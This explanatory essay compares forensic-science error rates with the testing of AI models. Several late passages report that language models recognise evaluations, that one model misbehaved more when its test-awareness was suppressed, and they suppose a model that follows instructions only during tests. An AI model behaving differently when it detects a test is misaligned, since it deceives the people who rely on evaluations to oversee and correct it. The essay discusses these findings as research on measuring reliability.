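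Performance can vary by item as well as by examiner. Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, gave 228 examiners cartridge cases from two models of gun that had been in general circulation. Examiners correctly identified 99% of same-gun pairs from HiPoint pistols, which leave many marks, but only 87% from Berettas, which leave fewer. They called almost all of the remaining Beretta pairs inconclusive. False identifications were rare for both models (five in total), and no examiner made more than one error of any kind. The clustering in the Ames study may therefore not be typical, although each examiner here had only eight comparisons, too few to reveal much about individuals.

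AI systems often make more errors on some types of input than on others. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Microsoft's program was wrong on 6.3% of the faces overall, but it made no errors on lighter-skinned men and misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Someone who used it only on darker-skinned women would see more than three times the overall error rate, even if the test had measured everything correctly. Those programs are long out of date, but publishing only an overall benchmark score can still hide a gap like this.

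### Which answers count as errors?

The error rate calculated from the Ames table depends on how one counts the 735 inconclusives. Baldwin and colleagues kept them in the total but did not count them as errors, which gives a false-positive rate of 22 in 2,178, or 1.0%. The President's Council left them out of the total and got 1.5%. Counting them all as errors would give 757 in 2,178, or 35%.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, review the dispute over whether an inconclusive decision can be an error. Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argued in 2020 that it can, because an examiner should give a definite answer when the marks are clear enough to support one. They suggested that a panel of experts, or the consensus among participants in a study, could settle which comparisons deserve an inconclusive. Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler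 replied in 2021 that an inconclusive means only that the evidence is insufficient. The examiner hasn't claimed that the guns were the same or different, so can't be right or wrong about that.

Dror and Scurich have identified a real problem with the usual scoring, under which an examiner who answered "inconclusive" to everything would have a perfect record and be useless. But Guyll and colleagues point out that under Dror and Scurich's remedy, an examiner who correctly identifies the gun has made an error if the panel decides that the comparison should be inconclusive. The panel can also be wrong, since experts can agree on an incorrect answer.

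Swofford and colleagues, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, think two error rates give too little information when there are three possible answers. They want researchers to publish every outcome for same-source and different-source items, as in the Ames table above. (They would separately assess whether an examiner followed the prescribed method.) They illustrate the point with two invented methods.

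| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method 4, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Methods 3 and 4 both have false-positive and false-negative rates of 1%. But Method 3 is four times as likely to give an inconclusive result when the sources differ as when they are the same, while the reverse is true of Method 4. The likelihood ratios for the same source are therefore 1/4 and 4, a 16-fold difference. If the odds were even beforehand, an inconclusive result leaves a 20% chance that the source is the same with Method 3 and an 80% chance with Method 4.

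Real studies differ in a similar way. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (Luby and Kadane, 2025) compares a 2011 fingerprint study with the bullet comparisons from a later firearms study. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes the firearms study, which had 173 volunteers. Fingerprint examiners failed to reach a definite answer 2.2 times as often when the prints came from the same finger as when they didn't. Firearms examiners failed to reach a definite answer a third as often when the bullets came from the same gun as when they didn't.

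The imbalance was larger in the Ames study, where examiners judged 1% of same-gun comparisons and 34% of different-gun comparisons inconclusive. An inconclusive result was therefore about 33 times as likely if the guns were different, which makes it fairly strong evidence for a defendant, even though "inconclusive" sounds like no evidence at all. Guyll and colleagues found the same tendency, with inconclusive results about 3 times as likely for different guns among Berettas and 56 times as likely among HiPoints. They urge prosecutors to disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

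Laboratory policy is part of the reason. Some laboratories, including the FBI's, do not let examiners eliminate a gun based on its individual marks unless they have a physical gun to examine. In the Ames study, 45 examiners answered "inconclusive" to all ten of their different-gun comparisons, 96 never did, and 77 did for some. An "inconclusive" from one of the 45 may only mean that the examiner saw no match but was not allowed to say so. The same answer from one of the 77 is more likely to mean that the marks were poor. A court that doesn't know the laboratory's policy can't tell which meaning applies.

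Luby and Kadane tried to estimate how many inconclusives are due to the examiners. The items are probably the cause if every examiner finds the same quarter of them inconclusive, and the examiners probably are if a quarter of them find every item inconclusive. Real data fall in between, so Luby and Kadane compared how much inconclusive rates varied between examiners with how much they varied between items. When they counted the examiners' share of the inconclusives as failures, the failure rate for different-source fingerprints rose from 0.1% to 4.2%. For different-source bullets, it rose from 0.8% to 51%, even among examiners willing to make eliminations based on individual marks.

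Luby and Kadane are careful to call these numbers failure rates. The rates measure how often examiners fail to reach the right answer, which matters to a police force deciding whether to send bullets to a laboratory. The 51% is not useful to a juror who has heard an examiner declare a match, because in nearly all of those failures the examiner refused to declare anything.

For that juror, how inconclusives are counted matters less than the dispute suggests. Among definite answers in the Ames study, examiners declared a match for 1,075 of 1,079 same-gun comparisons and 22 of 1,443 different-gun ones, a likelihood ratio of about 65. Including inconclusives in both totals raises the ratio to about 98. Both ratios are correct if applied to the right starting odds. The ratio of 98 applies to the odds before the examiner has looked at the cartridge cases, and 65 applies to the odds after learning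 that the examiner will give a definite answer. In this study, getting a definite answer of either kind already made the same gun somewhat more likely.

Inconclusives are a bigger problem if examiners use them differently in real work. Cuellar (2025) notes in *The Neglected Error* that they are far more common in firearms studies than in casework. An examiner who declines a hard comparison in a study may feel pressure to decide when a detective is waiting. If such pressure had led examiners in the Ames study to declare a false match in one in ten of the 735 inconclusives, the false-positive rate would have risen from 1.0% to 4.4%.

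A similar disagreement arose over a study of handwriting examiners. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argued that leaving out inconclusives raised the study's false-positive rate from 3.1% to 3.6%. He also objected that the researchers had counted a wrong answer as an error only if the examiner was definite, so "probably written by the same person" did not count as an error when different people had written the samples. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that examiners use the different levels deliberately to convey different strengths of evidence. That is reasonable, but jurors who hear "probably" also need to know how often that answer is wrong. A table with a column for each level would give them the error rates for both definite and "probably" answers.

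AI benchmarks often have the opposite bias. Many give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and three colleagues argued that this scoring rewards guessing, since a guess might earn a point and can't lose one. They proposed telling models to answer only above a stated level of confidence and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the level is 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with a 90% chance of being right then gains nothing on average by answering, and one with a lower chance does better to decline.

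OpenAI compared two of its own models on a quiz of short factual questions. One got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the other got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Subtracting accuracy from 100% gives error rates of 76% and 78%, which makes the first model look slightly better, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

### When the test-taker knows it is a test

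Most forensic proficiency tests are open, so examiners know they are taking one. In *The Proficiency of Experts*, Garrett and Mitchell describe fingerprint tests sold by a commercial supplier, Collaborative Testing Services. The tests arrive by post and have no time limit or supervision. The supplier invents a crime for each test, and in 2013 one participant commented that the supposed criminals were the cast of the TV show "Glee".

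Knowing that they are being tested could raise or lower examiners' error rate. They may take more care when they know somebody will mark their answers. Garrett and Mitchell also cite a defender of firearms examination who suggested that examiners take less care, because many resented tests that kept them from their real work.

In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) analyse a 2023 test that shows another way awareness can make results worse. CTS gave about 280 examiners test-fired bullets from a known gun and asked whether that gun had fired any of four others. It had fired none. One of the four came from an obviously different type of gun, and nearly everyone ruled it out. On the other three, examiners declared a false match 19% of the time. Firearms tests from the same supplier generally have error rates of 1% or less.

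The examiners' professional association investigated and found no mix-up of samples. Some participants had assumed that a test must contain at least one match. One had wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results, and so chose the nearest definite answer. Such expectations distort a test, but Scurich and Albright argue that they may be even stronger in casework. A detective who submits a suspect's gun often expects a match, and some submission forms are worded almost as requests for one.

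A blind test avoids the artificiality of an announced test because the examiner takes it for ordinary work. The Houston Forensic Science Center has used blind tests since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the center extended them from toxicology to DNA, fingerprints and other sections. For the firearms tests, staff outside the section fire bullets from guns that the police plan to destroy, guns in the laboratory's reference collection or colleagues' own guns. They often mark the bullets with ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so they can tell afterwards which gun fired which. Then they package the evidence as the police would and submit it with an invented offence.

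Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report the results of 51 such cases. Examiners never declared a false match or a false elimination, but they answered "inconclusive" to 119 of 386 same-gun comparisons (31%) and 106 of 143 different-gun ones (74%). A false match was possible only in the 143 different-gun comparisons, and examiners reached no decision in most of those. Whenever they eliminated a bullet, they relied on a visible difference between types of gun, so the results include no example of an examiner correctly separating bullets from two similar guns.

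The Houston figures have other limits too. The laboratory deliberately included hard items, so the share of inconclusives is probably higher than in its casework. A second examiner checked every comparison, so the results describe the laboratory's whole procedure, whereas the Ames study tested individuals. Measuring the effect of blindness itself would require an open test with similar items and similar examiners.

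Language models can recognise tests too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human raters and 50% for random guessing. More capable models have been released since then.

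Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. When Anthropic researchers suppressed internal activity linked to recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. That is worrying for anyone who relies on tests of whether an AI agent stays within its instructions. It is probably less of a concern when someone asks whether two medicines can be taken together, since a model has little reason to give a real patient a worse answer.

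A user can copy Houston's approach more easily than a crime laboratory can. The pharmacists in the invented hospital example could slip a few prescriptions with tenfold overdoses into the day's queue, in the usual format, and keep a private list of them. They would need to intercept the planted prescriptions afterwards, but very little in them would show the model that it was being tested.

### When the test items are unlike the real ones

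Garrett and Mitchell collected the results of 39 CTS fingerprint tests from 1995 to 2016. On average, 7% of participants made at least one false identification. This rate is per participant, not per fingerprint. If a typical test had 12 prints, each with the same independent risk of a false identification, 7% per participant would correspond to about 0.6% per print.

The rate also varied widely from test to test. In one 2006 test, 23% of participants made a false identification, and in one the next year only 4% did. Examiners are unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so most of the change probably came from the test items. There is no accepted measure of how hard a fingerprint comparison is, so it is difficult to say which of these tests was closer to real work. Garrett and Mitchell think most of the tests were too easy, because the prints were usually clear, unlike many from crime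 scenes. The supplier's president has explained that "Easy tests are favored by the community."

A test's format can affect its error rate as much as its difficulty does. In some firearms studies, researchers gave examiners a closed set, in which every questioned item matched one of the known items. Examiners could then look for the closest match, and each correct pairing narrowed the choice for the remaining items. The council's figures, which Cuellar reproduces, show 2 false positives in about 10,200 definite answers across four such studies, or 1 in 5,103. In the Ames study, an item might have no match, as in real casework. The false positive rate there was 1 in 66, nearly 80 times higher, and 34% of answers were inconclusive, compared with 0.2% in the closed-set studies.

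Multiple-choice benchmarks help AI models because the right answer is always among the options. A model can find it by rejecting the others, which it can't do when a user asks the same question without giving options.

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. For the 2024 study *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Aryo Gema and colleagues had experts recheck thousands of questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or wording that made the right answer unclear. These errors can make a good model look worse than it is, but they can also make a very high score suspicious. A model that scored 98% would have to agree with the key on at least two-thirds of the faulty questions, perhaps because it worked out what the question-writers meant or because it had seen the key.

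A model may have seen a benchmark's answers during training, because developers train models on text from the internet, where many benchmarks are freely available. Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) by writing more than 1,000 new problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest models of the time did about equally well on both, so a leaked benchmark does not always inflate a model's score. But a user can't tell from the public score alone whether it is inflated.

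Even a fair test on fresh items can mislead if users' inputs differ from the test items. For example, hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 study, Andrew Wong and colleagues checked the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%. At the alert threshold Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

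### Is an imperfect error rate better than none?

Garrett and Mitchell know that the fingerprint tests are flawed but still want judges to use them. They treat the results as a lower bound on the error rate in the field, because nobody has shown that the tests are harder than casework or that only weak examiners take them. Like Koehler, they expect any laboratory that thinks this is unfair to show that its own error rate is lower.

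This is a good answer to an examiner who claims never to make mistakes. But the lower bound holds only if nothing in ordinary work catches errors that the test lets through. Baldwin and colleagues told their volunteers not to use their laboratories' usual review by a second examiner. If such reviews catch many false matches, the error rate among reports that reach a court could be lower than in the study, even if the real comparisons are harder. Scurich and Albright doubt that the reviews help much when the second examiner already knows the first one's answer. In the one study of firearms casework they cite, the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know it.

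Defenders of firearms examination can also point out that the larger studies agree. The Ames study found a false-positive rate of 1.0% with new Rugers. Guyll and colleagues found 0.6% with used Berettas and HiPoints, and they cite another study that found 0.9% with deliberately difficult items. This agreement makes it less likely that the Ames result was due to the choice of gun, but it doesn't address weaknesses that the studies share, such as relying on volunteers who knew that researchers would check their answers. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* concludes that self-selection and missing answers rule out any statement about error rates across a whole discipline. That seems too strong if it means that a court should learn nothing from the studies. They show that many examiners can tell guns apart far better than chance, and the 2023 test shows that a large group can also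 do very badly.

An imperfect error rate is most useful when we know whether it is likely to be too high or too low. If a benchmark's questions are easier than the user's and some of them have leaked, a 2% error rate on the test is a reason to expect at least 2% in use. If the benchmark also has faulty answer keys, the rate in use could be below 2%, because some of the errors counted against the model may be the testers' mistakes.

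An imperfect error rate can also be worse than none. A hospital that trusted Epic's published figures might have felt no need to check the sepsis model on its own patients. Without any figures, it would have had a much stronger reason to check before relying on the alerts.

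## How low an error rate can testing establish?

Even a test with none of these faults can only rule out error rates above a level that depends on how many questions it contains. A model that makes an average of one mistake in 5,000 answers has an 82% chance of answering all 1,000 questions on a test correctly, which would give it a measured error rate of zero.

To find how high the true rate could plausibly be, call it L and assume that errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability of n correct answers in a row is then (1 − L)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

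*(1 − L)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − L) ≈ −3. When L is small, ln(1 − L) is very close to −L, so

*L ≈ 3/n*

If a model makes no errors in n independent tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n. That is 3% after 100 tests and 0.3% after 1,000. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million error-free tests. Someone who can prove that the one output they care about is correct doesn't need that many.

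The committee on DNA evidence did this calculation in its 1996 National Academies report. A laboratory with no errors in 1,000 tests has an upper limit of 0.30% on its error rate. For a laboratory with one error, the formula must also include the probability of exactly one error, nL(1 − L)ⁿ⁻¹, and the limit rises to 0.47%. The committee noted that the two results are not significantly different.

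The same calculation weakens the committee's argument about Cellmark, which made two early mistakes and then completed 450 tests without error. The upper limit on the error rate after that many error-free tests is about 0.7%. The committee rejected 0.35% as an estimate of Cellmark's error rate, but a laboratory with that rate would pass 450 tests in a row about one time in five.

Only tests in which the error could have happened count towards n. The invented pharmacy's trial included only 100 dangerous prescriptions, so even if the model had caught them all, its false-negative rate could plausibly have been as high as 3%. Houston's blind firearms tests produced no false matches in 143 comparisons of items fired from different guns, which gives an upper limit of 2.1%, twice the false-positive rate in the Ames study.

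A 95% limit of 0.3% means that a test with no errors would be unlikely if the true rate were higher than 0.3%. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%. Calculating that chance requires a starting belief about the rate, as it did with the court's false-positive rate. If every possible error rate seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that the next output is wrong after n correct ones is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.1% after 1,000. Someone about to act on one answer may find this more useful than the upper limit, but it depends on that starting belief.

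### Many outputs and related tests

An error rate that is tolerable for one output may not be tolerable for thousands. If each output has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 independent outputs is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. At that rate, a patient with one prescription faces a 0.1% risk, while a hospital that processes 1,000 prescriptions a day should expect at least one error on most days.

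The formulas also assume that each test adds new information. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, but its developers made them from 100 templates by changing the names and numbers. If a model always gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the benchmark provides only as much information as 100 tests, and a perfect score supports a limit of 3%, not 0.3%. Usually the results for different versions are only partly correlated. A standard approximation divides the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions count as about 180, and the limit is roughly 1.6%.

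### The argument over safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. A commonly quoted requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

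Testing cannot establish an extremely low failure rate in any reasonable time. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. An engineer who tested one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate.

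Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At that rate of improvement, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

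Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that a Bayesian who starts with no useful information about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it an even chance of lasting a million hours after the same test, the Bayesian would essentially have to have believed that before the test.

AI models that answer questions are easier to test than flight-control software, which has to respond many times a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure in testing would be 1.3 years instead of a million years. They excluded such systems because their subject was real-time control, but a model that a pharmacist consults now and then is much more like a system with one input a day.

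Running a model three million times may therefore be affordable, but it is harder to know which answers are wrong. If the pharmacists' answer key has one mistake per 10,000 prescriptions, a perfect model will disagree with it about 300 times, and somebody has to investigate each disagreement. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made a similar point about cheap simulation in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*: it allows much longer tests, but the remaining doubt is about the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the other evidence available.

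### Adding evidence about the design

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such other evidence with a record of failure-free operation. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers can seldom justify. In the conservative method, they state one or two beliefs they can defend, and the analysis uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

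In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatal accident to support, with 95% confidence, the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The classical calculation is 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles.

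Suppose that engineers are already 90% confident, from work on the car's design, that it is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the car is either exactly 100 times safer (90%) or just barely worse than a human driver (10%), since testing would expose an even worse car more easily. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the failure-free miles must provide a likelihood ratio of only 19/9, or about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles. If the engineers were only 10% confident at the start, they would need a likelihood ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

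This improvement is real but limited. If a model's target is one error in a million and engineers are already 90% confident that its true rate is one in 100 million, they need about 750,000 tests instead of three million. If they were already 95% confident, they would need no tests, because they would already believe the claim strongly enough. The method shows how much of the final confidence comes from the prior evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini's main point still holds.

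The prior evidence is hard to get for a language model, because nobody can verify its design the way engineers verify a simple program. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's prior evidence could come from a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop. The pharmacy could similarly use a conventional program, which programmers could check line by line, to block any dose above a fixed maximum.

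A single failure can remove the method's advantage. For a stricter claim of about 0.41 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, one fatal accident during testing raises the required distance to 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A Bayesian analysis that starts by treating all rates as equally likely would require 1.15 billion miles.

Updating a system also makes its old test results less informative. If a car has driven the 69 million miles and the company then updates its software, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the new version needs about 19 million more failure-free miles when engineers are 99% sure it is no more dangerous than the old one. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original version needed. The requirement can rise because the engineers had direct evidence about the first version's design but have only a comparison for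 the second. The same applies when a developer updates an AI model and cites the previous version's record.

The least favourable assumptions also depend on what is being estimated. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives them for the chance that software will handle its next m inputs without failing. Setting m to 1 gives a cautious estimate for a single output.

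### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The 3/n rule counts every correct answer the same, whether the model was nearly certain to give it or almost gave a wrong one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how close a model came to failing. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will produce a particular bad output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They can do this by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to the words of the bad output.

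Jones and colleagues then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the bad output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Ten times as many queries has halved the number of zeros, from eight to four. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. They fit a line describing this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in their sample and extend it to larger numbers of queries. The statistics of extreme values gives some reason to expect the pattern but does not guarantee it.

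The forecasts were tested on models in Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families, using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the probability of failure on the worst query in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. For samples of 900 and deployments of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts are useful to a developer who would otherwise have seen no failures, although a factor of ten is a wide margin.

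The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may find new uses for a model and attackers may adapt to it. They also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, but companies may need to extrapolate from thousands of test queries to billions of real ones. A pharmacy could use the method to forecast how likely its model is to approve the worst of 100,000 overdoses, but it would first need a sample of similar overdoses.

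Later work has found cases where the forecasts fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested forecasts of the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word when given toxic prompts from real conversations. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, apparently with little or no loss of safety or performance.

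Another approach makes rare failures more common during the test. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe model and then reweighting them. For example, if the unsafe model is 100 times as likely as the real one to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one-hundredth. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 for a given query, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But results still depend on which queries are tested. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), estimates of how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of computing resources varied substantially with the set of prompts.

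### When a clean record proves little

A long run of tests without failures can even reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Each success adds confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, but with some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls as successes accumulate.

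Even a good system should fail eventually. After several million tests without a recorded failure, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is hard to believe, and it becomes more likely that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures. Software simple enough to have no faults at all is an exception, since it could pass any number of rigorous tests that catch every failure, but a language model is not plausibly fault-free.

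Error-free test results are even weaker evidence if a system behaves differently when tested, as some models may when they detect a test. Suppose one model always follows its instructions and another does so only during tests. Both will pass every test, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even three million passes would not change the odds between the two models. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as tests the model cannot detect or records of its behaviour in ordinary use.

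This matters most for claims about misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that assessment for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review adds no separate evidence of how the models behave outside tests.

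## How can an error rate be matched to the case at hand?

Running more tests makes an error rate more precise but doesn't make the tests more like the case. A pharmacist with a blurred scan of a child's prescription would learn little about how the model does on such scans from a million tests on clean scans of adults' prescriptions. To address this problem, forensic scientists want tests run under conditions like those of the case, and evidence that the examiner used the same method that those tests measured.

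### Two kinds of validity

The President's Council drew a similar distinction in its 2016 report, which the defence cited in *Chester*. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is accurate enough for its intended use, that an examiner who repeats it gets the same result, and that different examiners agree. Validity as applied concerns the particular case. It requires that the examiner has shown in proficiency tests that they can use the method reliably, and that they did so in that case. An expert who gives the jury an error rate must also show that the samples in the underlying studies are relevant to the facts of the case.

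The council tied these two kinds of validity to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The rule requires reliable principles and methods and, separately, an expert opinion that reflects their reliable application to the facts. Since 2023 its text has also required the party offering the expert to show that both requirements are more likely than not met. Furman explains that many courts had been leaving them to the jury as questions of how much weight to give the testimony. The Seventh Circuit left nearly all of the defendants' objections to the jury in *Brown*, three years before the change.

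According to Swofford and colleagues, anyone who relies on a forensic result should ask what method the analyst applied, how well that method distinguishes between the possibilities (such as same gun or different guns), and how relevant the data on its performance are to this examination. Answering the first requires evidence of what they call method conformance, meaning the analyst followed the procedures that define the method. The second is about method performance, which researchers measure on items whose true source they know.

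Evidence that a method works cannot replace evidence that the analyst followed it, or vice versa, because an analyst can follow every step of a useless method or carelessly skip steps of a good one. Performance data also apply to a case only if somebody can check that the analyst followed the method. If the written procedure amounts to "compare the marks and use your judgement", nearly anything conforms to it, and a study of the method combines results from many different methods used by different analysts.

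Swofford and colleagues add that agreement between analysts affects how far pooled results apply to any one of them. If all analysts reach the same answers on the same items, an error rate from the whole group is a good guide to the analyst in the case. The pooled rate from the Ames study of cartridge cases is a poor guide to any one examiner's error rate, since five examiners made 20 of the study's 22 false matches.

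### Testing voices under the conditions of the case

Recording conditions matter in forensic voice comparison. An expert might compare a threatening telephone call with a police interview to help a court decide whether the same person is speaking in both. The recordings will differ even if the speaker is the same, because telephone lines cut out high and low frequencies, interview rooms echo, and people shout in one setting and mumble in another. A system that rarely errs on pairs of clean studio recordings could do much worse on this pair.

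Validation means testing a method on items with known answers, under stated conditions, to learn how well it performs under those conditions. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (2021), by Geoffrey Morrison and colleagues, recommends using test speakers who represent the relevant population, such as adult men with a particular accent, and recordings that reflect the conditions of the case. In the example above, each test pair would contain one recording like the telephone call and one like the interview. The expert should tell the court which population and conditions they chose, so that the judge can consider whether the tests are close enough to the case and whether the system did well on them.

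An earlier exercise shows how much work this takes. In 2016 Morrison and Ewald Enzinger built a test around a real case in which a man had telephoned a financial institution's call centre. The police had interviewed the suspect in an echoing room with a noisy ventilation system. Morrison and Enzinger reproduced the background noise, echo and file-compression loss in recordings of Australian men whose identities they knew. They then invited other laboratories to try their systems on these recordings.

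The test set had 61 speakers, whose recordings formed 111 same-speaker pairs and 9,720 different-speaker pairs. Each voice appears in many of the different-speaker pairs, so those 9,720 comparisons provide much less information than the same number of independent tests would. Benchmark questions made from shared templates have the same problem.

No test set will match a case in every respect, so an opposing lawyer can always find a difference. A difference matters only if it changes how often the system errs, and researchers can often check that by varying one condition at a time. If adding traffic noise to the test recordings doesn't change the error rate, then traffic noise in the real call is a weak objection.

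### DNA from several people

The earlier DNA formula assumed that each sample held one person's DNA. A swab from a gun or a door handle often holds a mixture from several people, and many combinations of profiles could have produced it. Laboratories analyse these mixtures with probabilistic genotyping software. An analyst enters the measurements, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, for example how many times more probable the measurements are if the mixture came from the suspect and two unknown people than if it came from three unknown people.

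In 2016, the President's Council found enough published evidence to endorse some of these programs, but only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and the total amount was above the method's minimum. Outside that range, it thought too few independent studies existed to say how reliable the programs were.

Developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, replied with more data. In *Internal validation of STRmix* (2018), Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues pooled tests from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. The likelihood ratios became less informative for both contributors and non-contributors as the amount of DNA fell and the number of people rose. A good program should behave this way, because such samples contain less information. Testing outside the approved range was the right way to answer the council's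 objection, but the council also wanted independent testing, which this study did not provide.

*United States v. Gissantaner* (2021) concerned a mixture outside that range. Police had found a pistol with DNA from three people on it, and STRmix linked Daniel Gissantaner to only 7% of that DNA. The reported likelihood ratio was 49 million. A district judge excluded the result, but the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed. It cited a study in which STRmix had wrongly favoured including a non-contributor about 1% of the time, mostly with low ratios. The court was right to look at the size of the ratio. False ratios of 3 are much more common than false ratios of 49 million, so the 1% rate for all false inclusions is little help in estimating how often a non-contributor would get a ratio this large.

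A likelihood ratio of 49 million is difficult to check directly. If a program's ratios are correct, they average 1 among people who did not contribute to the mixture. Each ratio is the probability of a result if the person contributed, divided by its probability if they did not. Averaging over non-contributors multiplies each ratio by the second probability, which cancels the denominator and leaves the first probabilities, and these add up to 1 across all possible results. So at most one non-contributor in 49 million can get a ratio of 49 million or more, because otherwise those people alone would pull the average above 1. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would take about 150 million comparisons without a false ratio that high. A computer can easily simulate that many non-contributors, but it would be comparing them with the same few thousand mixtures.

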